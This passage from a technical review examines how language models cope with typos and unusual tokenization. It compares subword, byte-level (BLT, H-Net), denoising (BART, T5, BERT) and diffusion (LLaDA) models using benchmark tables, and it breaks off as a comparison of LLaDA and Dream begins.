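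The case is weaker for autoregressive models. At a 10% rate of character noise, the divergence ranged from 0.241 to 0.363 across all 18 models. The Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokenizer, ranged from 0.266 to 0.363, so most of the variation can occur without any difference in tokenizer. Within this family, the outputs of the larger models generally changed more.

### Training can remove differences between models

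Tao and colleagues also tested whether models agree because of their architecture or their training. They used eight encoders pre-trained in different ways, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5's encoder, which learned by restoring missing stretches of text. Before further training, $k$ for dropped words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7.

All eight then had the same contrastive training, which teaches a model to give matching sentences similar vectors and non-matching sentences dissimilar vectors. After 5,000 steps on 50,000 sentence pairs, $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all of them.

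| Spread between the eight encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped words | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Random characters | 29.7% | 13.0% |

With 20% of words missing, T5's encoder now kept 74% of its score and BERT 73%. Later training can therefore remove a difference in robustness between pre-training methods, which makes it hard to credit denoising pre-training with a fine-tuned model's robustness.

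Some of the initial disagreement probably arose because the original models weren't built to produce useful sentence vectors. E5-Mistral-7B did not follow the common curve. The paper counts it among the models that never had contrastive training, but the paper's own list of models describes it as contrastively trained.

### Splitting words differently without misspelling them

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the tokens alone by keeping the text the same but splitting it into unusual tokens, such as "c" and "at" for "cat". One version of the test split tokens at random, and another split everything into single characters.

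Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance when the text was split into tokens at random and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. These averages are not corrected for guessing, so they overstate how much ability survived on multiple-choice tests. The MMLU results follow, with chance-corrected retention calculated from them.

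| Model | Normal tokens | Random splits | Single characters | Retention with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% | 16% |

The effect of splitting the same text into different tokens depends heavily on the model. Qwen performs well on splits it never encountered in training, but OLMo performs close to chance when its input is split into single characters.

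Unusual splits can improve accuracy. Splitting text into characters raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Grouping the digits of large numbers from the right instead of the left raised its arithmetic accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

During instruction tuning, models learn to answer fluently when words are split in unusual ways. Base models given text split into single characters produced mostly misspelled nonsense. But when Zheng and colleagues asked Llama models to repeat an oddly split word, the base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. Neither could reliably tell a correctly spelled but oddly split word from a real misspelling. On that test, where guessing gives 50%, the base version scored 48.2% and the tuned version 55.8%. The base model apparently recognizes the words but treats them as misspelled and continues in the same style.

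*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* traces part of this ability to pre-training. As OLMo-2-7B trained, its internal representations of re-split prompts and of prompts with typos moved closer to those of the normal prompts in every layer examined except the last.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives evidence that splitting can still cause errors. In one example, a model answered a question about ostriches correctly after "bury", which its tokenizer splits in two, was replaced with "hide". But this changes the word as well as the split, so it is weaker evidence than a test that splits the same word in different ways.

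### Separating re-splitting from lost information

Typos in 10% of words change how the tokenizer splits only about a tenth of the text, whereas Zheng and colleagues changed the splits throughout. For a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, the new splits alone should therefore reduce performance only slightly at ordinary typo rates, and most of the loss probably comes from the changed letters. For OLMo, the new splits could cause much more of the loss.

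A test by Tao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss in embedding models comes from re-splitting. They gave the same contrastive training to three subword models and to CANINE, which reads individual characters, so a typo can't change how it splits a word. With 10% of characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the subword models kept 53% on average. If reading characters is CANINE's only advantage, re-splitting explains 17 of the 47 points that the subword models lost, or about a third. The estimate is uncertain because CANINE's pre-training also differed.

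The number of altered tokens, too, is only part of the explanation. When dropped words and changed characters altered the same number of tokens, dropped words moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. A misspelled word still provides clues to its meaning that are lost when the word is dropped.

An evaluator with an open model can separate the two effects by adding a third condition: correctly spelled text in which each chosen word is split into as many tokens as its misspelled version. For "applle", which has three tokens, the control might be "apple" split into "a", "pp" and "le". The loss then has two parts:

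$$\text{clean} - \text{misspelled} = (\text{clean} - \text{re-split}) + (\text{re-split} - \text{misspelled})$$

Suppose accuracy is 80% on clean text, 78% on the re-split text and 71% on the misspelled text. Re-splitting then accounts for 2 of the 9 points lost, and the changed letters account for the other 7.

### How byte-level models avoid re-splitting

A byte-level model reads the bytes that encode the text, so it needs no fixed vocabulary of word pieces. The word "apple" is five bytes, and the typo "applle" keeps all five and adds one. Byte sequences are several times longer than token sequences, so they take much more computation to process. Newer models therefore group bytes into larger units before most of the processing.

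The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, introduced, calls these units patches. It works as follows.

1. A small language model estimates how hard each byte is to predict, using the entropy of its probabilities $p(v)$ for the 256 possible bytes:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

2. BLT starts a new patch where the entropy is high or rises sharply. The first letter of a word is often hard to predict, while the rest may be easy.
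3. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector.
4. A large transformer processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes.

H-Net, a byte-level model, learns during its main training where to divide the text. It compares the vectors at neighboring positions and starts a new chunk where they differ enough. A typo can still move the boundaries in both models, but their encoders receive the individual bytes, so a misspelled word doesn't turn into a set of unrelated vocabulary entries.

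### Results on noisy HellaSwag

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on HellaSwag with five kinds of noise, and Hwang and colleagues used the same kinds for H-Net. Only two resemble typos: one removes 10% of characters, and the other repeats 20% of characters up to four times. The other three randomize capitalization, capitalize everything, or turn the text into capitals separated by spaces.

| Noise | Llama 3 | BLT | Llama 3.1 | Token model | H-Net |
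|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Removed characters | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Repeated characters | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 31.6% | 31.1% |

The fairest comparison for BLT is with the Llama 3 model in the first column, which was trained on the same data with equal compute. BLT's accuracy on noisy input was about 8 points higher on average, but only 4.4 points higher with removed characters. BLT had an advantage because its entropy threshold was lowered after training, which improved its results but required more computation at test time.

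Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much data, almost matched BLT's accuracy on noisy input. The paper reports an average noisy accuracy of 64.3% for both models, but BLT's five results average 65.1%. More training can evidently make a subword model much more robust to these kinds of noise.

H-Net and the token-based model it was compared with had the same training text and the same computation per byte. On noisy text, H-Net's average accuracy was 40.9%, and the token-based model's was 32.3%. Changes in capitalization produced about four fifths of this lead. When characters were removed, H-Net led by 4 points, about the same as on clean text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also reports a large advantage on capitalized text, with 39.7% for its byte-level model and 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2 model.

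The chance-corrected score that Hwang and colleagues use can make a weak model look robust. In their smaller comparison, a byte-level model without chunks had an accuracy of 40.5% on clean text and 30.7% on noisy text, while the token-based model had 54.5% and 30.9%. The two models were almost equally accurate on noisy text, but the byte-level model got a robustness score of 36.9 and the token-based model got 20.2.

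Byte-level models also lose accuracy when the noise removes no information. Putting spaces between capital letters keeps every letter, yet it lowered BLT's accuracy by almost 23 points. So even without a tokenizer, a model can lose accuracy because the text looks unfamiliar as well as because information is missing.

Byte-level input can also make a model worse at some tasks on clean text. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two 350-million-parameter models trained on the same text in the same order. The byte-level model was better at manipulating characters, the BPE model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the remaining tasks.

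### Whether byte-level models learn more from noisy examples

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted existing subword models into byte-level ones by training them to imitate the originals. Conversion alone did not make the models more robust. The original Llama-3.2 3B scored 59.7 for robustness, compared with 59.1 for a version that read bytes but still produced tokens and 55.4 for one that both read and produced bytes.

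The model almost always placed its learned boundaries just before a space, so when capitals were separated by spaces, every letter became a separate chunk. Penalizing these boundaries reduced the accuracy lost to noise from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean text from 72.9% to 58.5% and on noisy text from 53.3% to 44.1%.

The researchers then fine-tuned three Llama versions on noisy HellaSwag examples for ten epochs. For this experiment, they used an earlier training checkpoint of the fully byte-level version.

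| Version | Noisy accuracy before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 54.1% | 57.2% | 3.1 points |
| Byte input, token output | 53.3% | 59.0% | 5.7 points |
| Fully byte-level | 47.5% | 56.7% | 9.2 points |

Both byte-level versions gained more than the subword model, but the fully byte-level one started much lower and finished behind it. The byte-input version finished 1.7 points ahead of the subword model because of its result on spaced capitals, where it scored 56.1% to the subword model's 46.6%. Averaged over the other four kinds of noise, the subword model was ahead by 0.2 points.

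The subword model also gained more on the noise that most resembles typos. Its accuracy rose by 7.3 points with removed characters and 9.5 with repeated ones, compared with 6.0 and 7.6 for the byte-input version. All three models had the same noisy fine-tuning, but the byte-level versions had extra training during conversion, so total data and compute were not equal. Still, the comparison shows that a subword model can learn to handle damaged spelling about as well as a byte-level one. A later section covers noisy training of existing models.

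## How BART is trained and whether it degrades less

BART is trained to reconstruct corrupted documents. Whether this makes it more robust to noisy input depends on the types of corruption used in that training and on whether any gain remains after later training on clean text.

### How BART learns

Pre-training repeats these steps over a large collection of documents:

1. A program damages a document, for example by removing some of its words.
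2. The encoder reads the whole damaged document.
3. The decoder predicts each token of the original document, using the encoder's output and the original tokens up to that point.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that the original tokens become more probable.

Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tilde{x})$$

Here $x_t$ is the original token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ are the original tokens before it, and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged document. Without $\tilde{x}$, the expression would be the autoregressive objective with its sign reversed. Lewis and colleagues point out that BART would become an ordinary language model if the damage removed all the information in the document.

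They tried five kinds of damage. The table applies each one to "The ferry leaves at noon. It returns at six."

| Damage | What the program does | What the encoder reads |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | Replaces random tokens with blanks | The ___ leaves at noon. It returns ___ six. |
| Token deletion | Removes random tokens and leaves no blank | The leaves at noon. It returns six. |
| Text infilling | Replaces each chosen span with a single blank | The ferry ___ noon. It returns at six. |
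| Sentence permutation | Shuffles the sentences | It returns at six. The ferry leaves at noon. |
| Document rotation | Makes the document start at a random token | noon. It returns at six. The ferry leaves at |

For text infilling, the program draws the length $k$ of each span from a Poisson distribution with an average of 3:

$$P(k) = \frac{3^k e^{-3}}{k!}$$

About 15% of spans have one token, 22% have two, 22% have three, 17% have four and 18% have five or more. Another 5% are empty, so the program inserts a blank where nothing is missing. Because one blank can stand for any number of tokens, the model also has to learn to predict how many are missing.

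To choose among these, Lewis and colleagues trained models of similar size for a million steps on the same books and Wikipedia articles. Some results follow. SQuAD tests how well a model finds answers in a passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per token, so lower perplexity is better.

| Training objective | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) | News summaries (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
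| Autoregressive | 76.7 | 80.1 | 6.56 |
| Masked-word prediction | 90.0 | 83.5 | 7.06 |
| BART: token deletion | 90.4 | 84.1 | 5.87 |
| BART: text infilling | 90.8 | 84.0 | 5.83 |
| BART: sentence permutation | 85.4 | 81.5 | 7.89 |
| BART: document rotation | 77.2 | 75.3 | 10.59 |
| BART: infilling and permutation | 90.8 | 83.8 | 5.41 |

The final recipe combines text infilling with sentence permutation. It masks 30% of the tokens in each document, which comes to about ten blanks per hundred tokens, and shuffles all the sentences. The large model was trained this way for 500,000 steps on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text.

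All the scores in the table are for clean input. Testing the same models on misspelled text would have been a good way to find out whether denoising makes a model more robust, because the models were so similar in size and training data.

### How BERT and T5 differ from BART

BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens. It replaces 80% of these with blanks and 10% with other tokens chosen at random, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged (Namazifar, Tur and Hakkani-Tür, 2020, *Warped Language Models for Noise Robust Language Understanding*). BERT then predicts each selected token separately.

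Google introduced T5, an encoder-decoder model, in 2019 and trained it with span corruption. This method also removes spans of about three tokens on average, but it numbers the blanks, and the decoder outputs only the missing text. Here is how the three models might train on "The ferry leaves the island at noon."

| Model | Input | Target | Share of tokens selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | The ___ leaves the island ___ noon. | "ferry" and "at" | 15% |
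| T5 | The ferry (blank 1) at noon. | Blank 1: "leaves the island" | 15% |
| BART | The ferry ___ at noon. | The whole sentence | 30%, plus shuffled sentences |

BART, BERT and T5 are all trained by denoising, so comparing them can show only whether one form of denoising works better than another. To test whether denoising helps at all, an evaluator also needs a model trained without it, such as the autoregressive GPT-2.

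BERT's random replacements resemble typos more than anything else in these recipes, because the model receives a wrong token with no sign that it is wrong. They affect only 1.5% of tokens, and each inserts a complete vocabulary entry rather than the fragments of a misspelled word. In BART's published recipe, every visible token is correct.

### Which corruptions this training should help with

Comparing BART's training damage with the errors in real input suggests where it should be more robust.

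| Corruption | Closest damage in BART's final recipe | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences out of order | Sentence permutation | Large |
| Illegible passage replaced with BART's own blank | Text infilling | Large |
| Missing words with no blank | Text infilling, though it marks its gaps | Some |
| Words out of order within a sentence | None | Little |
| Typos and scanning errors | None | Little |

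Token deletion is closer than infilling to real missing-word errors, because the model has to work out where something is missing. It did about as well as infilling on most of the clean tests, but BART's final training recipe doesn't include it.

BART's training may even teach it to copy typos instead of correcting them. The decoder must reproduce the whole document, and the encoder sees about 70% of the tokens, so the model learns to copy them. If a web page in the training data contained a typo outside the blanks, the target output contained it too. BART does get a lot of practice at inferring words from the text on both sides, which could help with a misspelled word, but only if the model treats that word as unreliable.

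Fine-tuning on undamaged documents weakens the case further, because nothing in that stage rewards the model for keeping its ability to repair text. The type of task may matter too. In summarization, only the encoder reads the source document. In classification, both the encoder and the decoder read the input, so typos also reach the decoder, which had only original text during pre-training. Any benefit from denoising should therefore be greater in summarization. (Fine-tuning BART specifically to correct text is a different use, which a later section covers.)

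### BART and T5 on noisy bills

Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Text Data*, tested BART on summarizing text from BillSum, a set of about 23,000 US bills with human-written summaries. They replaced between 5% and 25% of the characters with those on neighboring keys. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the human-written summaries on a scale from 0 to 100.

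| Characters corrupted | BART-base | T5-base | T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.76 | 60.82 | 57.01 |
| 5% | 56.01 | 57.66 | 53.23 |
| 10% | 54.85 | 55.33 | 49.76 |
| 15% | 53.07 | 53.39 | 47.49 |
| 20% | 52.52 | 51.76 | 45.54 |
| 25% | 51.41 | 49.98 | 43.76 |
| Relative drop at 25% | 11% | 18% | 23% |

BART-base's summaries degraded less than T5-base's at every noise level, but T5-base's were still better until the noise reached 20%. Even 5% noise is heavy, since it damages nearly a quarter of five-letter words. For bills with ordinary typing errors, T5-base would have been the better choice.

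The relative drops probably understate both losses, because ROUGE-1 stays well above zero even when a summary is useless. A summary of the wrong bill, for example, would still share words such as "the" and "Act" with the reference.

These results don't show that denoising protects a model, because T5 is also trained by denoising. They also don't show that BART's kind of denoising is better than T5's. Bagla and colleagues added the noise before they split the data into training and test sets, so the models in each row of the table were fine-tuned on text as noisy as their test input. BART-base's advantage may be in learning from noisy examples rather than in reading unexpected errors. Model size also matters, since the two T5 models differ by 5 percentage points in relative drop.

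BART and T5 also use different tokenizers. Tao and colleagues changed 10% of characters at random and found that turning the clean token sequence into the noisy one took 71 edits per 100 original tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, which BART uses, and 86 with T5's. This difference might explain some of T5's larger loss. However, of the nine embedding models they tested, the one built on T5 had the slowest fitted decline under character noise.

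Another possible cause is the length of the bills. Misspelled text takes more tokens, so if the models had an input limit, less of each noisy bill would have fit. The paper doesn't give the models' input limits.

The study also reports no seeds or confidence intervals. DistilBART, a compressed version of BART that the study also tested, gives a rough idea of the random variation. Its scores were within 0.4 points of BART-base's at every level, sometimes above and sometimes below. The drops of BART-base and T5-base differ by 4.5 points, which is probably too much to be chance, but the cause of the difference is unknown.

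### Differences between models with the same objective

Bagla and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which were both trained to predict masked words. RoBERTa was trained on more text for more steps and uses a different tokenizer. The table gives their relative drops when 25% of characters are corrupted in both the training and test data.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | 19% | 15% |
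| Short movie reviews (SST-2) | 19% | 21% |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 60% | 45% |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 54% | 42% |
| Recognizing names (CoNLL) | 20% | 13% |

RoBERTa lost less on four of the five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. BART-base's advantage over T5-base was 7 points. The tasks use different scores, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable, but models with the same kind of objective can clearly show a gap like the one between BART and T5.

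The ranking of BERT and RoBERTa also depends on how they are used. Tao and colleagues tested sentence vectors from the pre-trained models without fine-tuning and found that RoBERTa was the most fragile. The decay rate $k$ under random character changes was 12.9 for BERT-base, 24.2 for BERT-large and 28.8 for RoBERTa. These results don't predict fine-tuned performance well, but BERT-large's decay rate was almost twice BERT-base's even though the two models share a training objective.

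### GPT-2 compared with BERT and T5

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-2, which was pre-trained without denoising, with T5-base and BERT, which were pre-trained with it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and downloaded BERT models that other people had fine-tuned. They altered the test inputs in eight ways, such as changing characters or removing nouns, and calculated what share of its score on the unaltered inputs each model kept. They concluded that GPT-2 was the most robust, followed by T5 and then BERT, although GPT-2 should have come last if denoising pre-training protected models from noise.

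However, GPT-2 usually started from a lower score. The table shows scores out of 100 on four tasks before and after the researchers changed characters with a probability of 10%. The noisy scores are calculated from the published clean scores and the share of each score that was kept.

| Task | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | 93.5 → 79 | 91.3 → 79 | 93.6 → 79 |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 83.1 → 36 | 72.1 → 70 | 85.9 → 56 |
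| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.8 → 78 | 87.7 → 83 | 88.7 → 83 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 84.9 → 49 | 70.2 → 37 | 86.4 → 49 |

On noisy text, GPT-2 clearly beat both other models only on MRPC, where models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. About two thirds of the pairs do, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67. GPT-2 scored barely above that even on clean text, so it had little accuracy above this baseline to lose. BERT's score on noisy text is close to the 33 that a model would get by always answering "no". Typos make two sentences look less alike, so BERT probably switched to "no" for most pairs. This is a serious failure by BERT, but GPT-2's lead doesn't mean that it understood the misspelled sentences.

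GPT-2's apparent advantage in summarization has a similar explanation. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, GPT-2 kept 82% of its ROUGE-1 score when the researchers changed characters in the articles, while T5 kept 59%. But T5's summaries of the noisy articles scored higher, 20.1 to 17.4. GPT-2 also kept 97% of its score when the researchers removed nouns from the articles, so its summaries can't have depended much on what the articles were about.

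Lewis and colleagues report that copying the first three sentences of an XSum article scores 16.3. If we treat that score as a rough floor, GPT-2 kept 22% of its advantage over the floor and T5 kept 21%, so the two models were about equally robust by this measure.

The results for missing words are a better test of what denoising should improve, because BERT and T5 were both trained to fill gaps. When the researchers removed nouns, BERT and T5 each kept 89% of their scores on duplicate questions, and GPT-2 kept 92%. On sentence similarity, BERT kept 56%, T5 57% and GPT-2 48%. These figures partly reflect the information lost with the nouns, but they show no consistent advantage for the models trained to fill gaps.

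Tao and colleagues' results suggest the same. Among their eight encoders with the same contrastive training, XLNet kept 77% of its score when 20% of the words were missing, while the others kept between 72% and 76%. XLNet learned by predicting tokens in random order, not by repairing damaged text.

### Errors in BART summarizers

A single typo can make BART's summary worse. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, give an example from Gigaword, a set of short news passages. A fine-tuned BART model correctly summarized a report on a meeting of European and Mediterranean ministers as a "first-ever conference on cooperation". When the researchers misspelled "conference" as "confecence" in the report, the model left out the conference and wrote that the ministers were meeting "in greece under heavy security".

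The researchers then replaced various shares of the words in the test set with real human misspellings, and BART's scores fell substantially on every measure. They also attacked the model with carefully chosen synonyms, a separate, worst-case test. Gigaword passages average 70 words, so a typo can easily corrupt the only mention of the main topic. A long bill repeats its important terms, which may be one reason BART handled the noise in BillSum fairly well.

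Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023) provide a better comparison of BART and T5 in *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, because they fine-tuned the models on the original dialogues and altered only the test input. Their changes to individual messages included typos, grammatical errors, speech-recognition errors and dialect. Two annotators, with a third to break ties, judged that the original summary still suited 97.5% of the altered dialogues.

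The table shows the percentage change in similarity between each model's summary and the human-written one. The third model, Pegasus, is also a denoising model, trained to regenerate missing sentences.

| Dataset | BART-large | T5-base | Pegasus-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetSumm (customer support) | 13.37 ± 0.68 | 14.44 ± 0.82 | 17.18 ± 1.04 |
| TODSum (bookings and similar tasks) | 3.87 ± 0.16 | 3.86 ± 0.17 | 3.50 ± 0.17 |
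| SAMSum (chats between friends) | 6.57 ± 0.25 | 6.72 ± 0.28 | 6.59 ± 0.26 |

BART and T5 were practically equal on two datasets. On TweetSumm, BART's score changed by about 1.1 points less than T5's, which is roughly the margin of error for the difference. BART therefore did not show the clear advantage it had on BillSum, even though BART-large has 400 million parameters and T5-base 220 million. Pegasus changed the most on TweetSumm and the least on TODSum, so the ranking of the three models depends on the dataset.

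Gupta and colleagues' formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a summary that improves counts the same as one that worsens by the same amount. The results therefore measure how stable the models were rather than how much quality they lost. The study also tested two instruction-tuned models, one based on BART and one on T5, without fine-tuning them on these datasets. They were less stable than the fine-tuned models, which suggests that training after the denoising stage has a large effect on robustness.

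### Newer comparisons across model types

In a study of real typos, the models that lost the least performance were denoising models. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, fine-tuned nine models on clean text in up to six languages. They then tested the models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognizing names, and classifying requests. Errors affected about 8% to 15% of the words.

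| Model | Type of training | Average absolute drop |
|---|---|---|
| mT5 (five sizes) | Denoising, encoder-decoder | 2.3 to 3.0 points |
| XLM-R | Denoising, encoder only | 3.3 points |
| mBERT | Denoising, encoder only | 3.6 points |
| Falcon-7B | Autoregressive | 3.7 points |
| BLOOM-7B | Autoregressive | 4.3 points |

The models differ in many ways besides denoising, so this is weaker evidence for denoising than it appears. The researchers think mT5's result comes mainly from its larger amount of training text. By their count, its English data was 3.6 times as large as Falcon's and 24 times as large as BLOOM's. The averages also cover different languages, because the study tested Falcon in only four languages and BLOOM in at most four per task.

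The advantage also depends on the task. The autoregressive models did especially badly at recognizing names, where they have to label each word without using the words that follow. In a test of judging English sentence pairs, Falcon-7B's score fell from 90.7 on clean input to 84.6. This was a slightly smaller loss than that of the 3-billion-parameter mT5, a denoising model that fell from 90.1 to 83.1. The 13-billion-parameter mT5 lost less than either, at 5.3 points.

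*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) found the opposite pattern in detecting events in Bangla news. Encoder models did better than generative language models on clean text but lost more when the text contained spelling or speech-recognition errors. The F1 score of one encoder, BanglaBERT Large, fell by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 7.9 points after training on a mixture of clean and noisy text. The models weren't matched in size or training data, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either, but it does show that reading in both directions is not enough to make a model robust.

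### What a random starting point can show

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, compared pre-trained BERT and RoBERTa with a network of the same design with random weights. They made tiny changes to the input token vectors, chosen to disturb the model as much as possible, and measured how much the last layer's output changed. BERT's output changed less than the random network's, and RoBERTa's changed least.

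The researchers suggest that masked-word prediction gives a model some resistance to altered input. But the random network had no pre-training, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of masking from the effect of learning a language. An autoregressive model might also have been more stable than the random network. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT suggests that the amount of training matters, since both models predict masked words.

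The experiment also did not test typos or measure accuracy. A typo replaces whole tokens, which is a far larger change than a slight shift in their vectors.

### Tests that hold data and size fixed

Namazifar and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that changed only the corruption used in pre-training. They trained two 56-million-parameter models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with BERT's recipe and the other, called a Warped Language Model, with a quarter of the masks replaced by inserted and deleted tokens. They chose insertions and deletions because speech recognition often adds or drops words.

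They fine-tuned both models to interpret spoken requests for flight information, using either human transcripts or the output of a speech recognizer that got 15.9% of the words in the test set wrong. The table shows the share of requests that each model interpreted entirely correctly, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT recipe | With insertions and deletions |
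|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts | Human transcripts | 83.2% | 84.2% |
| Human transcripts | Speech recognition | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| Speech recognition | Speech recognition | 67.9% | 70.1% |

After fine-tuning on human transcripts, speech-recognition errors lowered the BERT model's accuracy by 24.9 points and the Warped model's by 24.6. Training with the new damage raised accuracy by 1.3 points on noisy input and 1.1 points on clean input, so it hardly narrowed the gap between them. Fine-tuning on speech-recognition output instead raised both models' accuracy on noisy input by about 10 points.

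The benefit may have been small partly because the new damage matched little of the noise. Most of the recognizer's errors were wrong words, at 11.5% of the total word count, and both recipes already included random wrong tokens. Inserted and deleted words together made up only 4.4%. The experiment also used only one pre-training run for each recipe.

This comparison of two denoising recipes leaves open whether denoising is better than autoregressive training. Testing newer sets of matched models on typos could help answer that, because the models differ little apart from their training objective. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, along with versions that switched from one objective to the other. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares masked-word prediction with autoregressive training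 and finds that the better objective depends on the task and the model's size. The best share of tokens to mask also depends on both, so BART's 30% is not necessarily better than BERT's 15%.

For BART itself, the best available comparison is with RoBERTa. Lewis and colleagues trained BART-large on the same 160 gigabytes of text as RoBERTa, with the same batch size and number of steps, and both models use GPT-2's tokenizer. Their clean scores are almost the same, with 94.6 each on SQuAD 1.1 and 96.6 for BART and 96.4 for RoBERTa on movie reviews. Bagla and colleagues tested versions of both models, but never on the same task. Fine-tuning the two large models on the same clean data and then adding typos to the test input would remove most of the alternative explanations for the BillSum result. Any remaining difference could still come from BART's decoder as well as from its training objective,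 and both models learned by denoising, so the test would show whether BART's recipe is better than masked-word prediction. (Diffusion language models, which also learn to fill masked positions, allow another test of the general idea.)

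## Whether diffusion language models resist noisy prompts

Diffusion language models learn by restoring damaged text, as BART does, but they are general-purpose chat models with billions of parameters. They are therefore a more current test of whether denoising training makes a model robust.

### How masked diffusion training works

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Pre-training repeats these steps:

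1. The program draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a blank with probability $t$.
3. The model predicts all the missing tokens at once, using the visible tokens on both sides.

As in BART's training, each round makes the original tokens more probable. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{M}]\,\log p(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

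Here $x_0$ is the original text of $L$ tokens, $x_t$ is the damaged copy, and M is the blank. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 at a blank and 0 elsewhere, so only the blanks contribute to the sum. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, masking rates and choices of blanks. In a text of 100 tokens, a masking rate of 10% produces about 10 blanks and a rate of 50% produces about 50. Dividing by the masking rate $t$ gives both cases the same total weight.

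BERT masks a fixed share of the text, while LLaDA masks anywhere from almost none of it to all of it, so LLaDA can write an answer from scratch. It starts with only blanks, fills them all in, keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats.

In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) scaled this kind of training from LLaDA's 2.3 trillion tokens to 12 trillion. Their base model, iLLaDA, averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a 25-billion-parameter diffusion model that learns from text corrupted with random tokens instead of blanks.

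### Why this training may not help with typos

Yadav and colleagues point out that a diffusion language model denoises only its response, so it does not correct typos in the prompt. It might still handle them better than an autoregressive model does, because it can use the words on both sides of a typo from the start and processes the prompt again at every step.

LLaDA's pre-training doesn't train it to treat the words it is given as possibly wrong, either, because every visible token matches the original text and the loss excludes visible positions. In *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers*, Zalouk, Counathe and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general limitation of masked diffusion.

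Random tokens resemble typos more closely than blanks do. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) found that models learned to correct their own wrong tokens only if their training included some random-token noise. LLaDA 2.1 was fine-tuned with a mixture of blanks and random tokens, according to *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026). But DiffusionGemma's training adds noise only to the block of text the model is writing and leaves the prompt clean. iLLaDA's fine-tuning does corrupt prompts, but only with blanks.

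Diffusion models also use some parts of the prompt better than others, even though they read in both directions. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that the models were much more accurate when the relevant information was close to the blank.

### LLaDA and Dream with 32 kinds of noise

Yadav and colleagues compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream 7B, with LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B respectively. They used the instruction-tuned version of each model and tested them on TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

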